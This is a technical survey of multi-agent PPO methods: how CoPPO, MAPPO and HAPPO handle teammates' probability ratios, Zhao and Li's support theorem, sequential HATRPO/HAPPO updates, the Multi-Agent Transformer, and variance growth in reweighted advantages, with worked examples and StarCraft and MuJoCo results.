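CoPPO multiplies an agent's ratio by its teammates' ratios, while MAPPO, MASPO and MARS leave the teammates' ratios out. Experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues seem to favour including them, but Zhao and Li argue that they add only noise. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each experiment compared.

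### Three ways to clip a team's ratios

An algorithm can clip the joint ratio, multiply ratios that it has already clipped one by one, or clip only the agent's own ratio:

$$\text{clip}\Big(\prod_j r_j\Big)A, \qquad \Big(\prod_j \text{clip}(r_j)\Big)A, \qquad \text{clip}(r_i)\,A$$

Suppose three agents have ratios of 1.3, 0.9 and 1.0 on a sample with an advantage of +1, and ε = 0.2. The table gives the gradient with respect to the log-probability of each agent's action, using PPO's minimum in every case. The last column gives the highest joint ratio possible if every clip holds.

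| Design | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Highest joint ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the joint ratio | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Multiply clipped ratios | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.73 |
| Clip own ratio only | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.73 |

Multiplying clipped ratios limits the team as loosely as own-ratio clipping does, and it still passes the teammates' noise on to each agent.

Wu and colleagues found that clipping the joint ratio worked better on SMAC than clipping each agent's ratio separately and multiplying the results. On 3s_vs_3z, a map with three agents, joint clipping also gave steadier ratio products and gradients, which they suggest may explain the better results. Part of that steadiness arises because joint clipping sets tighter limits. With a threshold of 0.2, the product of three separately clipped ratios can range from 0.51 to 1.73, while a clipped joint ratio stays between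 0.8 and 1.2. Both methods include the teammates' ratios, so the result can't show whether an agent would do better without them.

### Joint clipping with 10 and 27 agents

Sun and colleagues compared clipping the joint ratio with clipping each agent's own ratio. Their joint-ratio PPO applies the single-agent objective to the joint policy. They ran both methods with ε at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on the StarCraft maps 10m_vs_11m and 27m_vs_30m, which have 10 and 27 agents. Joint clipping did better on both maps at 0.1, and its lead was larger at 0.5.

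Equal values of ε make this an unfair test of the two designs, because separate clips allow the team to change far more:

| ε | Joint clip | Separate clips, 10 agents | Separate clips, 27 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 14 | about 1,190 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 58 | about 56,800 |

The entries are the highest joint ratios that each rule allows. Joint clipping may have performed better simply because it kept the policy changes smaller, which would also explain why its advantage grew with ε. For these two maps, Sun and colleagues recommend only values of ε below the lowest value in the comparison.

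The ε for separate clips cannot be converted exactly to the ε for a joint clip. If all the ratios move in the same direction, separate clips need a range of roughly ε/N to match a joint clip at ε. If they move in random directions, ε/√N is closer. For 27 agents and a joint ε of 0.1, these ranges are about 0.004 and 0.019. Even a well-chosen range would not determine the size of the policy change, because clipped ratios can keep drifting, as Wijesundara and colleagues stress. Stopping both methods at the same measured KL divergence between the old and new joint policies would make the comparison fairer.

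The comparison gives some reason to clip the joint ratio when the goal is to keep ε = 0.1 for teams of different sizes. But Sun and colleagues warn that this requires an advantage defined over joint actions, which could limit the method to small teams.

### Advantage support and ratio support

Zhao and Li study teams in which each agent j has a reward of its own, written $u_j$ here, and the team's return is the sum of these rewards. An algorithm then has to decide which agents' rewards to add up in agent i's advantage, and which agents' ratios to multiply in its weight. Zhao and Li call these sets the advantage support and the ratio support. They record them in two symmetric matrices of zeros and ones, $S^A$ and $S^R$:

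$$A_i = \sum_j S^A_{ij}\,u_j - b_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{j:\,S^R_{ij}=1} r_j$$

Here $b_i$ is a baseline that doesn't depend on the actions. The team maximises the sum of the averages $\mathbb{E}[w_iA_i]$, without clipping. In MAPPO, $S^R$ is nonzero only on its diagonal, and every entry of $S^A$ is 1.

Their theorem gives the expected gradient for agent m at the old policy:

$$g_m = \sum_j (S^RS^A)_{mj}\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_j\,\nabla\log\pi_m\big]$$

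The proof uses the fact that agent m's ratio appears in the weight $w_i$ of every agent i whose ratio support includes m. Differentiating $w_iA_i$ with respect to agent m's parameters gives $w_iA_i\nabla\log\pi_m$, and at the old policy every $w_i$ is 1. The gradient there is therefore the sum of these agents' advantages times $\nabla\log\pi_m$, and the matrix product gives the number of times each reward occurs in the sum. Rewards that agent m's action can't affect contribute zero to the gradient on average.

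Take three traffic lights in a row, where each light's action affects its own reward and those of the lights next to it. The matrix of neighbours is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

An agent's objective can include its neighbours' advantages by setting $S^A = C$ and $S^R = I$, the identity matrix. Agent 1's ratio then appears only in $r_1(u_1+u_2)$. If the objective includes the neighbours' ratios instead, with $S^A = I$ and $S^R = C$, agent 1's ratio appears in $r_1r_2u_1$, from its own objective, and in $r_1r_2r_3u_2$, from agent 2's. When all ratios are 1, both choices multiply $\nabla\log\pi_1$ by $u_1+u_2$, by the theorem, because $IC = CI = C$.

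Using the neighbours in both places gives a different gradient:

$$C^2 = \begin{pmatrix}2&2&1\\2&3&2\\1&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Agent 1 now counts its own reward and agent 2's twice. It also counts agent 3's reward, which adds only noise because agent 1's action doesn't affect it. If every entry in both matrices is 1, every entry in their product is 3, or N for a team of N. The joint ratio then makes the gradient N times as large as MAPPO's without changing its direction. Zhao and Li adjust for this factor when they compare the two.

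The two options give different multipliers once the policies move. If agents 2 and 3 reach ratios of 1.2 and 1.1 while agent 1 is still at 1, agent 1's multiplier is $1.2u_1 + 1.32u_2$ under the ratio route but still $u_1+u_2$ under the advantage route. Zhao and Li argue that the ratio route is always noisier from then on, because the variance of a product of ratios grows exponentially with the number of agents, while rewards only add up. They conclude that each agent should use only its own ratio and put all information about other agents in the advantage. The best advantage support contains exactly the agents whose rewards the action affects, because omitting one of them biases the gradient and including any other agent adds noise.

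### Synthetic games

Zhao and Li measured the gradients directly in a one-step game with 20 agents on a ring. Each agent has four actions, and its payoff depends on its own action and those of the four nearest agents on either side. Widening the advantage support removed the same bias as widening the ratio support, but increased the variance much more slowly. When both methods had the same matrix product, widening the ratio support gave up to 9 times the variance.

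They then trained teams in four games. The first was a version of the ring game with many steps. The second was a directed dilemma, in which a tempting action harms only the agents further along the ring. The third was a congestion game, in which neighbours split the value of a resource they both choose. The fourth had separate groups whose members all affect each other.

The advantage support had a large effect in the dilemma and little effect in the other three games. In the dilemma, teams ended at −159 when each agent counted only its own reward, and at +158 when it also counted the rewards of its nearest neighbours or of a wider group. The ratio support made no visible difference in any of the four games, whether agents used their own ratios, their neighbours' or everyone's.

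With ordinary PPO settings, joint and own ratios still gave the same returns at 160 agents, but at 320 agents returns were 4 to 8 per cent higher with own ratios. With much larger and noisier updates, the joint ratio lowered returns in the dilemma and the ring game and had less effect in the other two.

### The traffic-signal task

For a more realistic test, Zhao and Li used a simulated Manhattan grid with 196 traffic signals. The table shows averages over three training runs and which rewards enter each agent's gradient according to the theorem.

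| Rewards in the advantage | Ratio | Rewards in the gradient | Team return | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | Own | 1,656.5 | 301 |
| Own and neighbours' | Own | Own and neighbours' | 1,659.5 | 286 |
| Own | Joint | All 196 | 1,070.6 | 946 |
| Own and neighbours' | Joint | All 196, weighted | 1,071.1 | 951 |
| All 196 | Own | All 196 | 1,068.1 | 969 |

Updates that included the ratios of teammates within one or two intersections did as well as updates that used only the agent's own ratio. Updates that used the joint ratio failed completely, which Zhao and Li attribute to the high variance of a product of 196 ratios.

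The last row suggests another explanation. MAPPO combines a team advantage with each agent's own ratio, without multiplying ratios together, and it failed just as badly. By Zhao and Li's theorem, it has the same expected gradient at the old policy as the joint ratio with each agent's own reward. In both cases, every signal learns from the summed rewards of the whole city, which obscures the effect of its own actions. This could be enough to explain all three failures.

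The clipping figures also fit this explanation. When the joint ratio was used, the clip affected only 4.1 per cent of samples over the last fifth of training. If the clip range was 0.2 and the joint ratio was roughly normally distributed around 1, the ratio's standard deviation was about 0.1, which would add little noise. The ratios may have varied more earlier in training, so these figures don't rule out Zhao and Li's account. However, the effect of the joint ratio can't be separated from that of the summed rewards in the traffic task.

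### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is exact only at the old policy, where every ratio is 1. Wu and colleagues' argument for including the teammates' ratios concerns later epochs, when the teammates' policies have changed and the advantages are out of date. Zhao and Li's claim that a larger ratio support has exactly zero benefit doesn't follow for those epochs.

In the two-agent game with rewards of 8, 6 and −12, agent 2's ratios kept agent 1's advantage up to date within a batch, but they also add variance. Both agents again start by playing A with probability 0.4, and agent 2 then changes its policy before agent 1 does. The table gives the gradient with respect to agent 1's score for A, the number that a softmax turns into a probability, using the joint advantage and no clipping.

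| Agent 2's new probability of A | True gradient | Average with own ratio | Average with both ratios | Variance with own ratio | Variance with both ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 0.48 | +0.06 | −0.67 | +0.06 | 21.4 | 23.1 |
| 0.32 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.40 | 21.4 | 19.8 |

At 0.48, including agent 2's ratio corrects the average and raises the variance by 8 per cent. With four or more samples, the correction outweighs the added variance. At 0.32, including the ratio lowers the variance. Zhao and Li's proof that the variance must rise treats the ratios as independent of the rewards, although both depend on the same actions.

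The correction is only partial in longer tasks. The teammates' ratios adjust for their actions at the current step, but the advantage is still based on everyone following the old policies afterwards.

*MA-FPPO* gives a formula for what a sum of own-ratio terms leaves out, compared with the joint ratio:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\Big[A\Big(\prod_i r_i - 1 - \sum_i(r_i-1)\Big)\Big]$$

For two agents, the expression in the inner brackets is $(r_1-1)(r_2-1)$. If both ratios are 1.1, it equals 0.01, while the own-ratio terms sum to 0.2. With 27 agents at 1.1, it equals 9.4, while the own-ratio terms sum to 2.7. The omitted amount is negligible in a small team after a small update, but it can become very large when the product of ratios is noisiest, so neither the theorem nor the variance formula settles which choice is better there.

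Clipping breaks the equivalence between the two routes as well. *One Act, Many Masks* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation for long-horizon agents, shows this in a simpler case that averages ratios instead of multiplying them. Suppose two samples have advantages of +1 and −1 and share a ratio of 1.3, with ε = 0.2. Averaging the advantages first gives zero, so the ratio stays the same. Clipping each sample separately removes only the positive sample's gradient, so the negative sample lowers the ratio.

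The theorem also assumes that the algorithm differentiates every ratio in every objective. CoPPO's pseudocode maximizes agent i's objective only over agent i's own parameters, so the teammates' ratios act as weights. In the row of traffic lights, agent 1 would learn from $r_1r_2u_1$ and receive no gradient from agent 2's objective. At the old policy, where $r_2 = 1$, its gradient would be the same as with its own ratio alone. If the agents share one network, the teammates' ratios act as weights only when the code blocks gradients through them.

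The theorem also doesn't cover HAPPO, Kuba and colleagues' method for updating agents one after another. HAPPO holds the preceding agents' ratio fixed while the next agent learns, and that ratio has usually moved away from 1 before the next agent takes its first step. Zhao and Li analyze only ratios that the algorithm differentiates jointly, though they still present their results as relevant to HAPPO.

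The theorem is even less useful when agents share a single reward, as in StarCraft. There are no individual rewards to choose between, so the advice on the advantage support doesn't apply. Zhao and Li maintain that agents should still use only their own ratios, because including their teammates' ratios adds variance.

### Where the findings conflict

Wu and colleagues' clipping test doesn't contradict Zhao and Li, since neither of its designs used each agent's own ratio alone. Sun and colleagues found that joint clipping gained most at the largest ε, while Zhao and Li found that joint ratios do worst when updates are large. Both findings can be true, because the same large ε doesn't produce equally large updates in the two designs. In a team of 27, a joint clip at 0.5 stops the update much earlier than 27 separate clips at 0.5. Zhao and Li matched the step sizes, and in their games the clip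 never affected agents' own ratios, so they could not have seen a benefit from a tighter limit on the team.

The remaining disagreement is about the later epochs. Wu and colleagues expect the teammates' ratios to improve an agent's gradient once the team's policies have changed, while Zhao and Li expect the ratios only to make it noisier. The two-agent game shows that the ratios can improve the gradient, but not whether they still do so in a team of 27.

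An experiment to decide this would have to separate two jobs that the joint ratio does in CoPPO, which are to weight each sample and to determine when its gradient stops. Four versions of the algorithm would cover the combinations:

| | Own ratio stops the gradient | Joint ratio stops the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Own ratio weights the sample | MAPPO | New |
| Joint ratio weights the sample | New | CoPPO without double clipping |

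All four would need to use the same advantages and separate networks and treat teammates' ratios as fixed, and each batch would end at the same measured KL divergence for the joint policy. After every epoch, the experimenters could collect fresh data with the partly updated team and use it to estimate the true gradient. Weighting by the joint ratio would increase the gradient's total error in every epoch after the first step if Zhao and Li are right, but reduce it, at least in small teams, if Wu and colleagues are right. If the joint ratio helped only as a stopping rule, the result would support joint clipping, as Sun and colleagues prefer, but with teammates' ratios left out of the weight.

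## Updating agents one after another

MAPPO and CoPPO update all the agents' policies at once, starting from the previous joint policy. Kuba and colleagues instead update the agents in turn, so that each one can respond to its predecessors' new policies. Their two algorithms are heterogeneous-agent TRPO (HATRPO) and heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO). "Heterogeneous" means each agent has its own network, and agents may differ in what they observe and do.

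A small game from their paper shows how simultaneous updates can conflict. Two agents each draw a number from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. The means are −0.25 and 0.25, so the average reward is about −0.06. Agent 1 gains by raising its mean because agent 2's is positive, and agent 2 gains by lowering its mean because agent 1's is negative. A trust region of δ = 0.5 lets each mean move by up to 1. If both agents take the full step together, the means become 0.75 and −0.75, and the average reward falls to −0.56. If agent 2 waits until agent 1 has moved to 0.75, it raises its own mean to 1.25, and the average reward is 0.94. Simultaneous updates would also have raised the average reward if each mean had moved by less than 0.5.

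### Splitting the joint advantage

Number the agents in the order of their updates. Write $Q(s,a_{1:m})$ for the expected return when the first m agents take particular actions in state s and the others follow their current policies. Agent m's share of the advantage is the difference its action makes, given the actions of the agents before it:

$$A_m(s,a_{1:m}) = Q(s,a_{1:m}) - Q(s,a_{1:m-1})$$

The advantage decomposition lemma states that these shares add up to the joint advantage:

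$$A(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{m=1}^{N} A_m(s,a_{1:m})$$

The lemma follows from writing out the sum. Every intermediate Q appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves $Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - V(s)$, the joint advantage. The lemma holds however the agents' actions combine, whereas DOP needs a weighted sum of separate critics. For the last agent, $A_m$ equals COMA's counterfactual advantage, because all its teammates' actions are fixed.

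In the two-agent game with rewards of 8, 6 and −12, each agent starts by playing A with probability 0.4, and the average return is −2.32. If agent 1 plays A, the expected return becomes −4, so agent 1's share of the joint advantage is −1.68. If agent 2 then plays A as well, the return becomes 8, so agent 2's share is +12. The two shares add up to the joint advantage of +10.32.

Kuba and colleagues use the lemma to search for good joint actions. If each agent in turn picks an action with a positive share, the joint action has a positive advantage. For five agents with ten actions each, the search checks 50 actions instead of 100,000 combinations, but it can miss the best combination. In the two-agent game, agent 1 would pick B, with a share of +1.12, and agent 2 would then pick B too, with a share of +7.20. The total of +8.32 is positive but lower than the +10.32 for both playing A.

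### A bound with one term per agent

The improvement bound for the team starts from TRPO's bound, applied to the joint policy. The lemma splits the surrogate into one part per agent. The penalty splits too. Agents act independently, so the logarithm turns the product of their probabilities into a sum, and the joint KL divergence in any state is the sum of the agents' own divergences. The result is

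$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge J(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^{N}\Big[L_m - C\,D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi_m,\tilde\pi_m)\Big]$$

Here $L_m$ adds up the average of $A_m$ over the old policy's state visits, with agents 1 to $m$ already using their new policies. $C$ is the same constant as in TRPO.

When agent m updates its policy, the terms of its predecessors are already fixed. Agent m can make its own term zero by keeping its old policy, because $A_m$ then averages to zero whatever the predecessors do. If every agent maximises its own term, no term is negative and the return can't fall. This holds for any update order.

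This bound can guarantee an improvement, like TRPO's and unlike the one Sun and colleagues proved for simultaneous updates, but only if the policy changes are tiny. With γ = 0.99, an agent's term can be positive only if its KL divergence stays below about 0.000013 in every state. Kuba and colleagues used this γ in their experiments, but they set HATRPO's limit on average divergence between 0.0001 and 0.001 on Multi-Agent MuJoCo and at 0.06 on StarCraft. The bound therefore motivates the algorithm but doesn't guarantee that updates of this size help.

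### The preceding-agent ratio

$L_m$ depends on the predecessors' new policies, but the batch contains only actions from the old ones. Reweighting the samples solves this. With $r_{1:m-1}$ for the preceding-agent ratio, the product of the ratios of agents 1 to m−1, the average of $A_m$ in a given state is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi_{1:m}}[A_m] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(r_m-1)\,r_{1:m-1}\,A\big]$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side shows why. Weighting the joint advantage by $r_{1:m-1}r_m$ gives its average when the first m agents use their new policies, which by the lemma is the sum of their m shares. Weighting it by $r_{1:m-1}$ alone gives the sum of the first m−1 shares. The difference is agent m's share. The −1 term doesn't depend on agent m's policy, so it doesn't affect the gradient.

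The whole team can therefore use one estimate of the joint advantage. CoPPO also multiplies by teammates' ratios, but it includes every teammate, and their policies may still be changing. Sequential updating includes only the ratios of agents that have finished updating for the round.

### One round of HAPPO

A round of HAPPO goes as follows:

1. The team collects a batch of data with its current joint policy.
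2. A centralised critic supplies the joint advantage A for each sample, as in MAPPO.
3. The algorithm draws a random order of agents and sets a weighted advantage M equal to A for every sample.
4. The first agent trains on the batch for several epochs with PPO's clipped objective, using M as the advantage.
5. The algorithm multiplies each sample's M by the first agent's final ratio. The second agent trains with the new M, and so on through the team.
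6. The critic trains on the observed returns, and the next round begins.

Agent m's objective is

$$L_m^{\text{clip}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r_m M,\ \text{clip}(r_m,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,M\big)\big], \qquad M = r_{1:m-1}A$$

The clip applies only to the agent's own ratio. Changes in its teammates' policies therefore can't reduce how far its own policy can move before clipping, as they can in CoPPO, but they can make its gradients larger or smaller without limit.

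Suppose agent 1 goes first in the two-agent game, with ε = 0.25 and a large batch. Its average advantage for A is −1.68, so its ratio for A falls to the edge of the clip interval, 0.75. Its probability of A drops from 0.4 to 0.3, and its ratio for B rises to 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. Agent 2 then trains on these reweighted samples:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Share of batch | Joint advantage | Weight | M |
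|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 16% | +10.32 | 0.75 | +7.74 |
| A | B | 24% | −9.68 | 0.75 | −7.26 |
| B | A | 24% | −9.68 | 1.17 | −11.29 |
| B | B | 36% | +8.32 | 1.17 | +9.71 |

Agent 2's average for A falls from −1.68 to −3.68, and its average for B rises from +1.12 to +2.92, so agent 2 also lowers its probability of A to 0.3. New data from the half-updated team would give the same averages if measured against the old return of −2.32.

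The team's return rises from −2.32 to −2.04 after agent 1's update and to −1.38 after agent 2's, but both updates move the team further from the best joint action. MAPPO would give the same result in this round, because agent 2's original average of −1.68 would already have moved it away from A. Updating in turn makes a difference when an earlier agent's update reverses what a later agent should do, as in the game with the product of two numbers.

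### What HATRPO does differently

HATRPO uses the same random order and weighted advantage M, but each agent takes one step instead of several epochs of clipped updates. The agent chooses this step to maximise its surrogate while keeping its average KL divergence at or below δ.

It first computes the gradient g of the surrogate, and then the direction $H^{-1}g$, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. This direction gives the most improvement for a given amount of divergence. H is far too large to invert for a neural network, so HATRPO finds the direction approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of H with vectors. The full step is

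$$\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g$$

The square root scales the step so that the estimated KL divergence is exactly δ. As in TRPO, a line search then shortens the step until the surrogate on the batch improves by a set fraction of the predicted amount. Kuba and colleagues used one half in their experiments. The next agent's M includes the resulting ratio, as in HAPPO.

### Why the guarantee ends at a Nash equilibrium

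A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which no agent can raise the return by changing only its own policy. Kuba and colleagues prove that the theoretical procedure, in which each agent exactly maximises its term of the bound, approaches such equilibria. The return never falls and has an upper limit, so it settles at some value. Because the order is random, every agent sometimes updates first, while its teammates still have their old policies. If an agent could still raise the return by updating first, the return would keep rising instead of settling.

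This shows that no agent can improve its penalised objective. No agent has a better policy without the penalty either, because the KL divergence has zero slope at the current policy, whereas the average advantage changes linearly with the action probabilities. If a better policy existed, a small enough step towards it would raise the average advantage by more than the penalty, and so improve the penalised objective.

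The two-agent game has three Nash equilibria. Both agents can always play A for a return of 8, both can always play B for a return of 6, or each can play A with probability 9/19 for an average return of −2.53. If each agent starts by playing A with probability 0.4, the team ends at B. Larger steps don't help when agents update in turn, because the first agent to move towards A would lower the return, which would break the guarantee that updates never lower it.

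The order of updates doesn't affect this outcome either, because both agents prefer B from the start.

### A guarantee without the KL penalty

HATRPO and HAPPO don't follow the theoretical procedure exactly, because HATRPO replaces the penalty with a constraint and HAPPO replaces it with a clip. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022) notes that the original paper derived them only as approximations, and gives a proof that covers both algorithms' own objectives. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) extends this work and tests a family of sequential methods known as HARL.

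The new argument uses the performance-difference identity. Suppose that in every state, $A_m$ averages at least zero under each agent's new policy. By the lemma, the joint advantage then also averages at least zero in every state. The identity then implies that the return can't fall, whichever states the new policy visits, so the proof needs no penalty for a change in the states visited.

For HAPPO, the proof rewrites the clipped objective as

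$$\mathbb{E}[r_mM] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\ (r_m-\text{clip}(r_m,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon))\,M\big)\Big]$$

The subtracted part is never negative, and it is zero near the old policy. So if the whole expression is at least as high under a new policy as under the old one, $\mathbb{E}[r_mM]$ is also at least as high, which means the agent's share is not negative.

This removes the need for tiny steps, but each agent must find the exact maximum and be able to choose its policy in one state without affecting its policy in any other. Neural networks can't meet the second requirement, because the same weights determine the policy in many states. Zhong and colleagues describe practical training as a few gradient steps on sampled data rather than exact maximization. Their theory also assumes that every agent sees the full state, while the agents in many of the experiments see only part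 of it.

### Separate networks

The proofs require each agent to have its own parameters. With a shared network, agent 1's update would also change agent 2's policy before agent 2 was updated, and the preceding-agent ratio wouldn't include that change.

Sharing a network can also severely limit the team's reward, as in Kuba and colleagues' game where half the agents must choose 0 and the other half 1. In their ablation on a simulated walking robot, HATRPO did worse with a shared network than with separate ones, and the gap was larger with six agents than with two. Even with a shared network, it still beat MAPPO. Zhong and colleagues later found that sharing hurts HAPPO too.

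However, sharing a network has an advantage when agents do the same job. On the StarCraft map 25m, which has 25 identical units, a shared network learns from 25 times as many examples as each separate network would.

### Results from 2021 to 2023

In the original experiments, HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO all won 100 per cent of games on three StarCraft maps, and Kuba and colleagues concluded that the benchmark, SMAC, was too easy to distinguish the methods. On Multi-Agent MuJoCo, HATRPO and HAPPO both beat IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. HATRPO also beat HAPPO on almost every task, which Kuba and colleagues attribute to HATRPO's explicit KL limit. However, they set the KL limit separately for different tasks, while all the PPO methods used ε = 0.2.

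SMAC was harder for HAPPO than those results suggested. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022) tested it on 15 maps, and it won almost no games on four of them. A year later, Zhong and colleagues trained it for two to five times as many steps on the same four maps and got much better results. The table gives win rates in per cent from the two papers.

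| Map | HAPPO, 2022 | MAPPO, 2022 | HAPPO, 2023 | HATRPO, 2023 | MAPPO, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25m | 0.6 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MMM2 | 0.3 | 81.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 0.0 | 93.1 | 76.6 | 93.8 | 80.0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0.0 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 78.8 | 85.0 |

HAPPO can therefore learn these maps, but it needs more data than MAPPO. This fits Wen and colleagues' explanation that parameter sharing speeds up learning among similar units, though the two studies may also differ in implementation. Zhong and colleagues tested 15 maps in all, including five from SMACv2, a more random version of SMAC with more varied units. HAPPO's median win rate was lower than MAPPO's on ten of the 15 maps. HATRPO's was higher than MAPPO's on seven, equal on two and lower on six.

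HAPPO did better where agents have different roles. It had a higher success rate than MAPPO in all five football scenarios. The gap was narrowest at 77.3 per cent against 76.8, and widest on a hard counterattack, at 88.1 per cent against 77.4. On a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, each controlling a different part of the body, HAPPO learned to walk and MAPPO learned nothing useful.

MAPPO used a shared network in the football and humanoid tests, so HAPPO's separate networks, rather than its sequential updates, could explain its lead. A test with two simulated robot hands is more informative because both methods used separate networks. HAPPO earned higher returns than MAPPO on all three tasks, each with three training runs. HATRPO also beat MAPPO and IPPO in an earlier test by Kuba and colleagues in which the agents did not share a network.

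Updating agents in turn added little training time in these tests. HAPPO took only 8 to 9 per cent longer than MAPPO to complete 10 million steps on two robot tasks, because updates account for a small part of the total time.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

HATRPO and HAPPO are still common baselines, although papers on newer methods report better results. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents them as evidence that training a team takes more than running PPO separately for each agent. *HCPO* (2025) reports that its hierarchical method had higher win rates than both on five SMAC maps.

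*ACPO* (2026) introduces a method that chains the agents together and uses MAPPO's hyperparameters. The method outperformed MAPPO and HAPPO on SMACv2 and matched or beat them on Multi-Agent MuJoCo. The paper also cites a 2024 finding that HATRPO is weaker on SMACv2 than HAPPO, MAPPO and QMIX. Zhong and colleagues had found HATRPO and HAPPO roughly equal on SMACv2, so the ranking of these two methods seems to depend on the setup.

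*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* reports that the variance of HAPPO's reweighted advantage reached about a million during training on the 17-agent humanoid. The paper attributes this to the preceding-agent ratio, which gets noisier for agents later in the update order, and says the high variance is likely to make the joint policy less stable.

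In the recent comparisons, sequential updates don't generally outperform simultaneous ones. The best evidence for sequential updates still comes from tasks where the agents clearly differ, but few of those experiments separate the effect of update order from the effect of network choice.

### The Multi-Agent Transformer

HAPPO's agents account for one another's updates during training, but they still act independently. Wen and colleagues introduced the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), in which each agent also sees the actions that the agents before it have just chosen. An encoder reads every agent's observations, and a decoder produces the actions one at a time. Agent m's policy is therefore $\pi_m(a_m \mid o_{1:N}, a_{1:m-1})$, where $o_{1:N}$ is all the observations, and the joint policy is no longer a product of independent policies.

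MAT trains with PPO's clipped objective and the joint advantage. It doesn't need the preceding-agent ratio because each agent receives the earlier actions as input, much like part of the state. If an agent improves its response to every combination of earlier actions, it doesn't matter how often its predecessors now choose each one. The batch already contains the earlier actions, so MAT can also train all agents in parallel, whereas HAPPO must update them one at a time.

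In the two-agent game, agent 2 can learn to match agent 1's action if it sees it. Matching earns 8 after A and 6 after B, so A then becomes the better choice for agent 1. But agent 1 might give up A before agent 2 has learned to match, because A initially returns −4 and B returns −1.2.

Training agent 2 first would avoid this. *SeeUPO* (2026), a method for language-model agents that act over several turns, updates the turns in reverse order for this reason. Its convergence proof uses backward induction, which solves the last decision first, to show that the method reaches the global optimum instead of just a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires later decisions to be made with knowledge of the earlier ones, so it doesn't extend to HAPPO's independent agents.

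MAT won at least as many games as MAPPO and HAPPO on all 15 StarCraft maps that Wen and colleagues tested, and it won 100 per cent of games on 27m_vs_30m. However, its agents must share their observations and actions at every step, so execution isn't decentralised. Wen and colleagues also tested MAT-Dec, a version with separate actors, which won fewer games than MAT on ten maps and tied on five. MAT-Dec beat MAPPO on nine maps and lost to it on three.

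## How an agent's place in the update order affects its update

In a HAPPO round, all agents train on the same data. When the first agent updates, its teammates still have the policies that collected the data, but by the time the last agent updates, all its teammates' policies have changed. The preceding-agent ratio partly corrects for this change but adds noise, which grows with each agent that updates.

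### Noisier and older estimates

HAPPO weights each of agent $m$'s samples by $r_{1:m-1}$, the product of its predecessors' ratios. By Zhao and Li's formula, the variance of this weight is $\prod_{j=1}^{m-1}(1+v_j) - 1$, where $v_j$ is the variance of predecessor $j$'s ratio. A common rule of thumb is to divide the batch size by 1 plus the variance of the weights to estimate how many unweighted samples the batch is equivalent to. The table shows this estimate for a batch of 4,000 samples when every ratio has a variance of 0.04.

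| Place in the order | Variance of the weight | Effective number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 3,400 |
| 9 | 0.37 | 2,900 |
| 17 | 0.87 | 2,100 |
| 27 | 1.77 | 1,400 |

As in CoPPO, the weight doesn't correct the advantage for changes in how the team acts at later steps, and the batch still contains the states the team visited under its old policies. The advantage and the states become more outdated with each agent's update, so the last agent to update is affected most.

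### How fast the variance can grow

In *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, Bang Giang Le and Viet Cuong Ta show that in any state

$$\text{Var}\big[r_{1:m-1}A\big] \le \xi^2\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[r_{1:m-1}\big]$$

where ξ is the largest absolute advantage. The expectation uses the predecessors' new policies, which weights every sample by the ratio once more. It therefore equals the average squared ratio under the old policies, or 1 plus the variance of the weight.

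They then construct a game in which this expectation grows exponentially. An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if at least half choose 1 and −1 otherwise. All agents start with equal probabilities, and each maximises its weighted objective minus 1.5 times the KL divergence. For the m-th agent,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[r_{1:m-1}\big] \ge \frac{1.5^{\,m-1}}{2}$$

This is about 330 for the 17th agent and 19,000 for the 27th.

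The growth comes from a feedback loop. For a joint action with an advantage of +1, the first agent raises the probability of its part from 0.5 to 0.75, a ratio of 1.5. The second agent's update weights the same sample by 1.5, so it raises the probability of its own part further, to 0.81. The third agent raises its probability to 0.87 and the fourth to 0.92.

The proof fits each update to a single sampled joint action, which makes the changes unusually large. In a team of 10 with a very large batch, choosing 1 has an average advantage of only about 0.25, and the first agent would stop at 0.58. Le and Ta describe exponential growth as a pessimistic case that depends on the task and the settings.

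They also measured the variance while training HAPPO on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, with the first agent's variance scaled to 1. It peaked at about 10 on a six-agent walker, about 100 on both a six-agent half-cheetah and an eight-agent ant, and more than 1,000,000 on a 17-agent humanoid. The humanoid's peak corresponds to an average growth factor of about 2.4 per predecessor.

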